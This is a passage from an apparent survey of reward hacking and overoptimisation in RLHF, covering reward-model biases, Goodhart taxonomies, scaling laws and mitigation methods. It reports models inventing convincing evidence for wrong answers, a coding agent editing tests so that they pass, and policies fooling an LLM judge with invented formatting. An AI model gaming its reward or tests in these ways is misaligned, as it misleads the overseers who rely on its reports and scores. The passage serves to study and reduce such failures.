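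Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues compared these judgments with gold labels. The labels for the answers came from evaluators without time limits, and those for the programs came from a full set of tests.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
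|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from evaluated arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems on which the model was wrong both before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the worst case, people did worse than chance despite spending as much effort as before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and some of their faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Models trained on correctness itself misled people far less often.

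*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training was far from ordinary. It cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never received the passages. So the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, the reward models couldn't recognise one, and training could only make the arguments more persuasive.

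Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on details other than the missing text.

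Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything either, but they didn't mention this in their paper. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its measurements still stand. They also did not retrain the programming model, which had received about a third of its problem descriptions without their endings. The human study shows what happens when a reward can't check whether an answer is correct and the policy mostly can't find a correct one, which is much narrower than the title of Wen and colleagues' paper suggests.

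### The choice model is wrong or merges people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same reward. Suppose a chatbot can suggest a dinner recipe with or without peanuts. For 80% of people the peanut recipe is better by 1, and for the 20% who are allergic it is worse by 10. The first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it wins 58% of all comparisons. The fitted reward therefore puts the peanut recipe ahead by 0.34, although it is worse by 1.2 when averaged over everyone, and at β = 0.1 training multiplies its odds by about 31.

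This happens because a choice can't express more than certain rejection. Someone who already turns down the peanut recipe every time has no way to show that it would put them in hospital. More comparisons from the same mixture of people would only make the 58% more precise. It would help to record who made each choice and fit separate rewards, or to have the chatbot ask about allergies. (Averaging rewards across people assumes that they are on a common scale, which is open to dispute.)

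A learned reward depends on whose choices it is trained on. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI selected evaluators partly for agreement with its researchers, and that roughly half of these evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. They also cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause is unclear.

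The choice model also causes some of the trouble with hidden error messages. Standard RLHF treats evaluators as if they had seen everything. Lang and colleagues replaced this assumption with the evaluator's actual beliefs in four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck. However, the researchers knew the simulated evaluators' beliefs exactly, which isn't possible with real evaluators.

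### The reward model learns a correlate of quality

Even if people choose the better answers, those answers may share other features, such as length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

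Longer answers were the typical finding of the early 2020s. Wang and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which answers grew longer during training, padded with repetition and elaborate formatting, and length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from RLHF. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites evidence that reward models turn a mild preference for longer answers in the data into a strong correlation between length and reward.

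Some newer reward models have the opposite fault and score long answers too low. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. For each school mathematics question, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded correct one of about 477 words. Padding should not change how often an unbiased model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. The oldest of the five did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with padding and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

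All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer contained such an expression, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Training on these scores therefore rewards a policy for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded correct answers, subtracted the average over short correct answers, and scaled the result to a direction p of length 1. Before the model computes a score, they replace the activation h with

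h − (p · h) p,

which removes whatever lies along that direction. This narrowed the gaps for length and hedging, and for a bias towards answers in certain positions, with little effect on accuracy elsewhere. It didn't work well for flattery, or for a tendency to score answers by how closely they resemble the style of particular language models.

Length is the easiest correlate to count, but there are others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. DPO, which has no separate reward model, seems to have the same problem. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined training pairs whose answers came from different language models. Features such as bold text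 and hash marks were enough to tell the models' answers apart, so a policy could learn the formatting without learning to solve the problem.

Removing one correlate can make a learned reward worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure to others. In an experiment it cites, balancing answer lengths in the training data reduced the correlation between reward and length, but it also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Whether length indicates a better answer depends on the prompt, so a correction that ignores the prompt can't separate the two cases.

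Rewards can favor longer answers even when they don't rely on human votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training against checklists that gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain. Longer answers satisfied more of those items, and answers grew longer during training.

### The policy moves to responses unlike the training data

A reward model can correctly rank all the responses people compared and still misjudge those the policy learns to produce. Suppose an answer's true reward is L − L²/10, where L is its length in hundreds of words, so the reward rises up to 500 words and then falls. If people compared only answers of 100 to 200 words, the reward model could learn the line 0.2 + 0.7L, which matches the true reward to within 0.03 in that range and ranks every pair correctly. At 1,500 words, though, the line gives 10.7, while the true reward is −7.5. Nothing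 in the data would have revealed the error, because longer answers really were better in the range people judged.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where a proxy stops tracking the goal because optimisation has pushed the system outside the familiar range. They compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such failures are hard to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply once it leaves that range.

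In an early example cited by Pan and colleagues, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games in 2018 against a reward model that they had stopped updating. In three of the games, the agents eventually reached high predicted scores but low actual scores. The KL penalty slows this drift, and new comparisons can correct for it.

### The policy interferes with the process that produces the reward

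In the examples so far, the policy changes only its responses, but an agent with access to files and tools can also change how its work is scored. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that rewrites its tests so that they always pass. Suppose a program fails three of ten tests and the reward is the share that pass. The agent can raise the reward from 0.7 to 1 by repairing the program or by editing the three tests. Editing the tests is usually easier, but the program would still fail the three original tests.

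A chatbot that only writes text can't edit its reward model, but it can influence the people whose next round of comparisons will train a new one. The line between fooling an evaluator and interfering with the evaluation therefore isn't sharp. The agent that discards its error messages is a borderline case, because it destroys evidence the evaluator would otherwise have seen. The robot hand fooled its evaluators without interfering with the evaluation, since it didn't move the camera.

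### How other classifications divide the errors

Pan and colleagues classified errors in rewards that people write by hand. Their three types are:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right goals in the wrong proportions.
- **Ontological error:** the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same goal, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Scope error:** the proxy measures the right thing in too few places, such as traffic speed on highways but not on local streets.

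They trained policies on nine such proxies, and in most cases made the policy's network 100 to 10,000 times larger to see whether the true reward fell.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
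| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
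| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In four of the five settings with reward hacking, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, for example, small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, and only larger ones blocked the ramp. In most settings the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even where hacking occurred.

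Misweighting led to hacking in one of four cases, and ontological errors led to it in three of four, but nine settings are too few to rank the types. Whether a setting counts as hacking also depends on what the experimenter varies. In the Riverraid setting with too little weight on smooth movement, more training did lower the true reward after an initial rise. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one task.

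The three types describe how a finished proxy differs from the true reward, so they apply only loosely to RLHF. Judging behavior after seeing only part of it resembles a scope error, and scoring length instead of quality resembles an ontological one. Misweighting could come from hurried votes, from combining the votes of people who disagree, or from the reward model. None of the types covers interference, though some Riverraid agents came close to it by exploiting a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

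Other classifications follow the training process more closely. The table gives the nearest category in each.

| Where the error enters | Casper and colleagues | Manheim and Garrabrant | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices differ from wants | Human feedback | None | Feature level |
| Evaluators can't see or check | Human feedback | None | Representation level |
| Choice model | Reward model | None | None |
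| Correlate of quality | Reward model | Causal | Feature level |
| Unfamiliar responses | Reward model and policy together | Extremal | Evaluator level |
| Interference | No clear match | Causal or adversarial | Environment level |

Manheim and Garrabrant take the measure as given and ask how optimisation breaks its link with the goal, so they have no category for errors in people's choices. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, without advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own.

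The remaining form, regressional Goodhart, can arise anywhere because it needs only random error. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow the same bell curve around zero, then responses that score 4 have an average true reward of 2. The score overstates the gain, but choosing higher-scoring responses still raises the average true reward, so this error alone does not cause reward hacking.

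Wang and colleagues sort hacks into levels by what the policy exploits: surface features of the text, differences the evaluator can't detect (such as between a sound proof and an invented one with the same final answer), the evaluator's blind spots, or the surrounding tools and tests. They put flattery at the feature level, which leaves open whether people really choose flattering answers or the reward model has exaggerated a weak pattern. The two causes need different fixes. They also present hacks as moving up the levels as policies become more capable. But they list camera-angle tricks at the highest level, and a simple simulated robot was already exploiting a camera angle in 2017.

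### Which errors better labels would fix

Careful labelling can greatly reduce the problem of hurried votes, and comparisons of fresh responses help when the policy drifts. Better data can also weaken false correlates. *Patterning in Practice* describes a project that selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million and trained reward models that were unusually robust to length and formatting. The paper itself tries a cheaper method, which reweights existing comparisons instead of collecting new ones. The overcorrected models that Fein and colleagues tested suggest that selecting data can also introduce a bias.

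Casper and colleagues distinguish problems that better methods could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones that would require a different approach. They include among the fundamental problems that people can't evaluate hard tasks well and that models can mislead them. In one study they cite, people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. However hard evaluators try, their choices can't provide information about a mistake they are unable to recognise. Labels also don't protect a reward if the policy can alter the score after labelling.

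They class the evaluator's limited sight as solvable, but Lang and colleagues' analysis is less hopeful. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward function can give an arbitrarily high score to success with the messages discarded, lower the score for success with them kept, and still predict every choice correctly. Unlimited comparisons would not rule out such a function, even if the developer knew exactly what the evaluator believed. To rule it out, the evaluator would have to see which command the agent ran.

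## What happens as optimisation pressure grows

The average size of a reward's errors is a poor predictor of how much damage they do in training. Optimisation favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score high because it is good or because its score is too high for its quality. As optimisation gets stronger, the selected responses tend to have more inflated scores. Overoptimisation begins when increasing the proxy reward no longer increases the true reward.

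### How selection magnifies a small error

The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no training, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A noisy reward scores each response at its quality plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. A flawed reward scores every response at its exact quality, except for one response in 1,000, which has a quality of −2 and gets a score of 6. The noisy reward is wrong by 0.8 on average and the flawed one by 0.008.

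| Responses sampled (n) | Noisy reward: score | Noisy reward: quality | Flawed reward: chance of an overrated pick | Flawed reward: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 100% | −2.00 |

With the noisy reward, half of every gain in score is error, but quality keeps rising. The flawed reward gives better quality than the noisy one up to 100 samples, but by 1,000 samples its entire quality gain has disappeared. A developer who checked the flawed reward's scores on 100 ordinary responses would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

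To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers convert n into a KL divergence. If no two responses tie, a response that beats a fraction u of the policy's responses becomes n × u^(n−1) times as probable. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the selected responses, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence levels off when there are few possible responses. With ten equally likely responses, for example, the divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3.

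### The gold reward model experiment

Tracing how true reward changes during optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

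The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the gain in gold score, in standard deviations. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method. Roughly, a measures how fast optimisation raises the gold score at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

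Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and about 1,400 samples. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, and the gain is 1.8. It falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. (The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

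Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge". Among 100 samples it was a description of a tornado, which had a much lower gold score. Among 30,000 it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

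The noisy reward in the table shows that independent Gaussian noise can't explain the fall. The researchers attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for proxies of every size, but *b* shrank steadily as they grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

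Over-optimisation was similar in the only two policy sizes compared. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

In these experiments, the gold score at any given divergence from the initial policy was about the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, and widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

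Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, because a policy can change in many ways that don't affect its reward. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels help. Suppose developers split a run into k equal parts and train a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score rises by b × d × log k. In the example with a peak gain of 1.8, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain at that distance to 3.0. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k, because the predicted gain grows without limit.

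### How much optimisation the data can support

In 2022 the researchers found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines two limits. If true rewards follow a bell curve, a divergence of K can raise their average by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about other responses, so it can do no better than the best of those 2pM.

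Suppose p is 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit only to 4.2σ. With the smaller dataset, a KL divergence above 6.4 can't raise the limit on the gain, and it leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors. The divergence developers allow should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since nobody knows p for real prompts, developers can use this rule to scale an existing divergence limit up or down, but not to set one from scratch.

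The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A fit to log M explained 99.0%, so for this proxy it is hard to tell whether √(log M) or log M fits better. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool without training a policy, and did not test human preferences.

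### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

The same rise and fall appears with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and three model sizes, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

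For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the constraint was loose, models did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted these results well, though a quadratic in d did equally well. IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two methods.

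A likely reason is that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other. During training, both often become less probable, so other responses must become more probable, including some that appear in no comparison.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, while the 6.9-billion one was less prone to it. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the gold-model experiment, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. Under DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate had little or no relation to how accurately its implied reward predicted people's choices.

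A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy, and this also holds for reward models that write their verdicts as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained such models to choose the better of two stories, using labels from a larger gold model. Some reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often on stories written by people, but the policies trained on their verdicts reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched settings. They also lost an average of 130 Elo points (a rating based on wins and losses) from peak to end, compared with 60 for policies trained on immediate verdicts. In one test, a reasoning model that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

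Part of this may be an artefact, because the gold model also answered without reasoning. When a different model compared outputs from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from policies trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 cases, close to half. A policy could also get a high gold score while its outputs became less varied. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained without reasoning began with the same line.

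With reasoning reward models, larger policies peaked sooner. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at about step 320, and one with 8 billion at about step 130. The gold-model experiment measured the peak by KL divergence, not training steps, so a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty can contain a reward's errors depends partly on how often the reward is wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed error. Error is light-tailed if large errors become rare at least exponentially fast as their size grows, as they do under a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential, for instance if errors twice as large are only eight times rarer.

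If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both. That policy's true reward may be no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

If rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can produce more responses that score above a very high threshold t while staying close to the reference policy. When the share of these responses increases slightly, the KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly the new share multiplied by log(new share / old share). This product stays small because the new share is small and, in a heavy tail, the old share is not small enough for the logarithm to offset that.

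The table shows this for error that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the eightfold tail just described. The new share is t^(−0.8). The last column shows how much optimisation the same gain would take if the error followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold t | New share above t | Average proxy gain | KL divergence | KL divergence, bell curve |
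|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 94 |

As the threshold rises, the proxy gain grows and the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no KL penalty of fixed strength would rule these policies out. In the last row, only about one response in 63,000 has changed, so users would hardly notice. The "catastrophe" is that a huge rise in measured reward brings no improvement. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may settle on others.

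If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But independence is a strong condition, and without it this result can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose, for example, that the measured reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but has large, normally distributed errors for middling ones, whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses, because a large error is more common than outstanding quality, so even the strictest selection can't push the average true reward above 1.

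Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B for 16,000 responses by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and so did scores from a smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings did too. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones.

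If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the falling gold scores reported in 2022 need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are not independent, and that the features that make a reward model overrate a response may also make the response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Heavy tails could still appear in future rewards. One option is to cap the reward, but that can introduce a new error. If a trading program's rewards were capped, for example, an enormous loss would be penalised no more than a loss at the cap. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. The order-2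 version equals log(1 + χ²), so it is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. For the three policies in the table it is 6.4, 12.8 and 19.2, so the penalty now grows with the proxy gain. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence limits the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward, the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

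### Alternatives to a stronger KL penalty

A strong enough KL penalty prevents reward hacking, but it also prevents almost all other learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which an unregularised model exploited the grader in up to 49.8% of its answers. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. Raychev and colleagues found that the weakest constraint they tried gave the best gold score, so the stronger constraints limited real improvement in their setting.

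Researchers have therefore looked for methods that distinguish reliable gains from unreliable ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it doesn't overestimate unfamiliar responses, and reports that training against it then needs no KL penalty. Two methods from 2026 instead change how the policy learns from the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that an exploit is often a narrow peak in the reward. If odd formatting fools a judge, a slightly different response may lose most of its score, while a good answer should stay good after a small change in wording. They therefore penalise steepness. With J as the average proxy reward, training maximises

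J − γ × (length of the gradient of J)².

The gradient measures how fast J changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights. A simpler variant keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. Steepness fell in the later part of each cycle, and the reward model's predictions for the policy's current responses became more accurate.

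Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at single responses instead. Since GRPO reinforces any response with a positive advantage, a wrong sign can reinforce a bad one. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to move to flip that sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group average.

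The features are the numbers that the final layer turns into a score. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, two responses that each have an advantage of 0.5, but lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group average, have Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the typical response less and now discourages the unusual one.

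The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The two papers used different judges and starting models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method and task | Model | Before reinforcement learning | With KL penalty only | With new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, instructions | Qwen 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
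| | Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | Qwen 3B | 26.3 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| SignCert-PO, summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| | Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| | Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| SignCert-PO, instructions | Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| | Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training went badly. On the instruction task, training with only a KL penalty made both models worse than they were before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO made little difference where the reward model was already good enough. Ono and colleagues also found that the smallest Pythia model scored lower on the gold model at the best point of its ordinary run than at the end of its SignCert-PO run, so the method does more than stop training early. But like Laidlaw and colleagues, they used the gold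 model to choose the settings for every method they compared.

The experiments with a gradient penalty also qualify the 2022 finding about KL penalties. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, yet the largest model won 52.8% of the time with a KL penalty and 44.2% without regularisation. In this setting, early stopping with a KL penalty worked better than early stopping alone.

Neither the gradient penalty nor SignCert-PO removed reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics with a small LLM judge that could see the correct answer. Without regularisation, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, and policies in such runs learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty, but the gradient penalty reached 75.7% when a program checked the answers. With SignCert-PO,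 the reward model still correctly ranked only 60% of pairs of the policy's responses, and the gold score collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak.

Both methods also depend on reward errors being fragile in some way. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might steer training towards a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong, though they did not observe this. A learned preference for flattery could be such an error, since rewording a flattering answer needn't make it less flattering. SignCert-PO has a similar weakness, because a reward model can have a strong and stable preference for the wrong answer.

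Only new information about the true reward can reveal such errors, so it matters which responses people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case with one good response and many different bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose there are 1,000 bad responses, which together make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output. Their true reward is −1 but the judge gives them +1, while the good response has a true reward of 0 and the judge scores it correctly. The judge's average error on the reference policy's output is only 0.002, but after training with β = 0.1 the policy produces bad responses 96% of the time.

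Labelling the reference policy's own responses is a very slow way to fix this, because almost all of them are good. If each label corrects only its own response, then even after 1.8 million labels there is a 95% chance that the trained policy would still give bad responses at least a fifth of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead take a policy already trained against the uncorrected judge, shift it towards its rarer responses, and have experts label samples from the shifted policy. About 20,000 labels then give a 95% chance of correcting all 1,000 bad responses. The difference may be smaller for a real judge, because one label can also correct its errors on similar responses. In their experiments on clinical notes and flattery, this kind of sampling reduced reward hacking, while labelling the reference policy's responses did not. Their guarantee assumes that the judge's errors stay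 within a known range, which they say developers typically can't verify.

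## Rewarding a model for agreement or confidence in its own answers

A self-referential reward comes entirely from the policy's own outputs or probabilities, so it adds no information about the true reward. It can still help if the policy tends to be right when its answers agree or when it is confident. Whether it keeps helping depends on whether that tendency persists through training.

### How the rewards measure agreement and confidence

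Agreement rewards need questions with a short final answer, such as a number. The policy answers the same question N times, a program extracts the final answers, and each response y gets the majority-vote reward:

r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y is the most common of the N, and 0 otherwise.

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning; Yuxin Zuo and colleagues, 2025) and SRT (self-rewarded training; Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) were developed independently, and both reward responses that give the most common final answer among those sampled. This is called the "majority" answer, even if no more than half of the responses give it. If eight responses end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9 and 5, the four that end in 12 score 1 and the others score 0. GRPO then gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

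Confidence rewards work without a final answer. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these rewards measure how concentrated the probabilities are. Below, p_t is the distribution at position t, p_t(y_t) is the probability of the token the policy chose there, and U gives every token the same probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare these four versions:

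| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over t of KL(U ‖ p_t) |
| Token entropy | minus the average over t of the entropy of p_t |
| Average log-probability | average over t of log p_t(y_t) |
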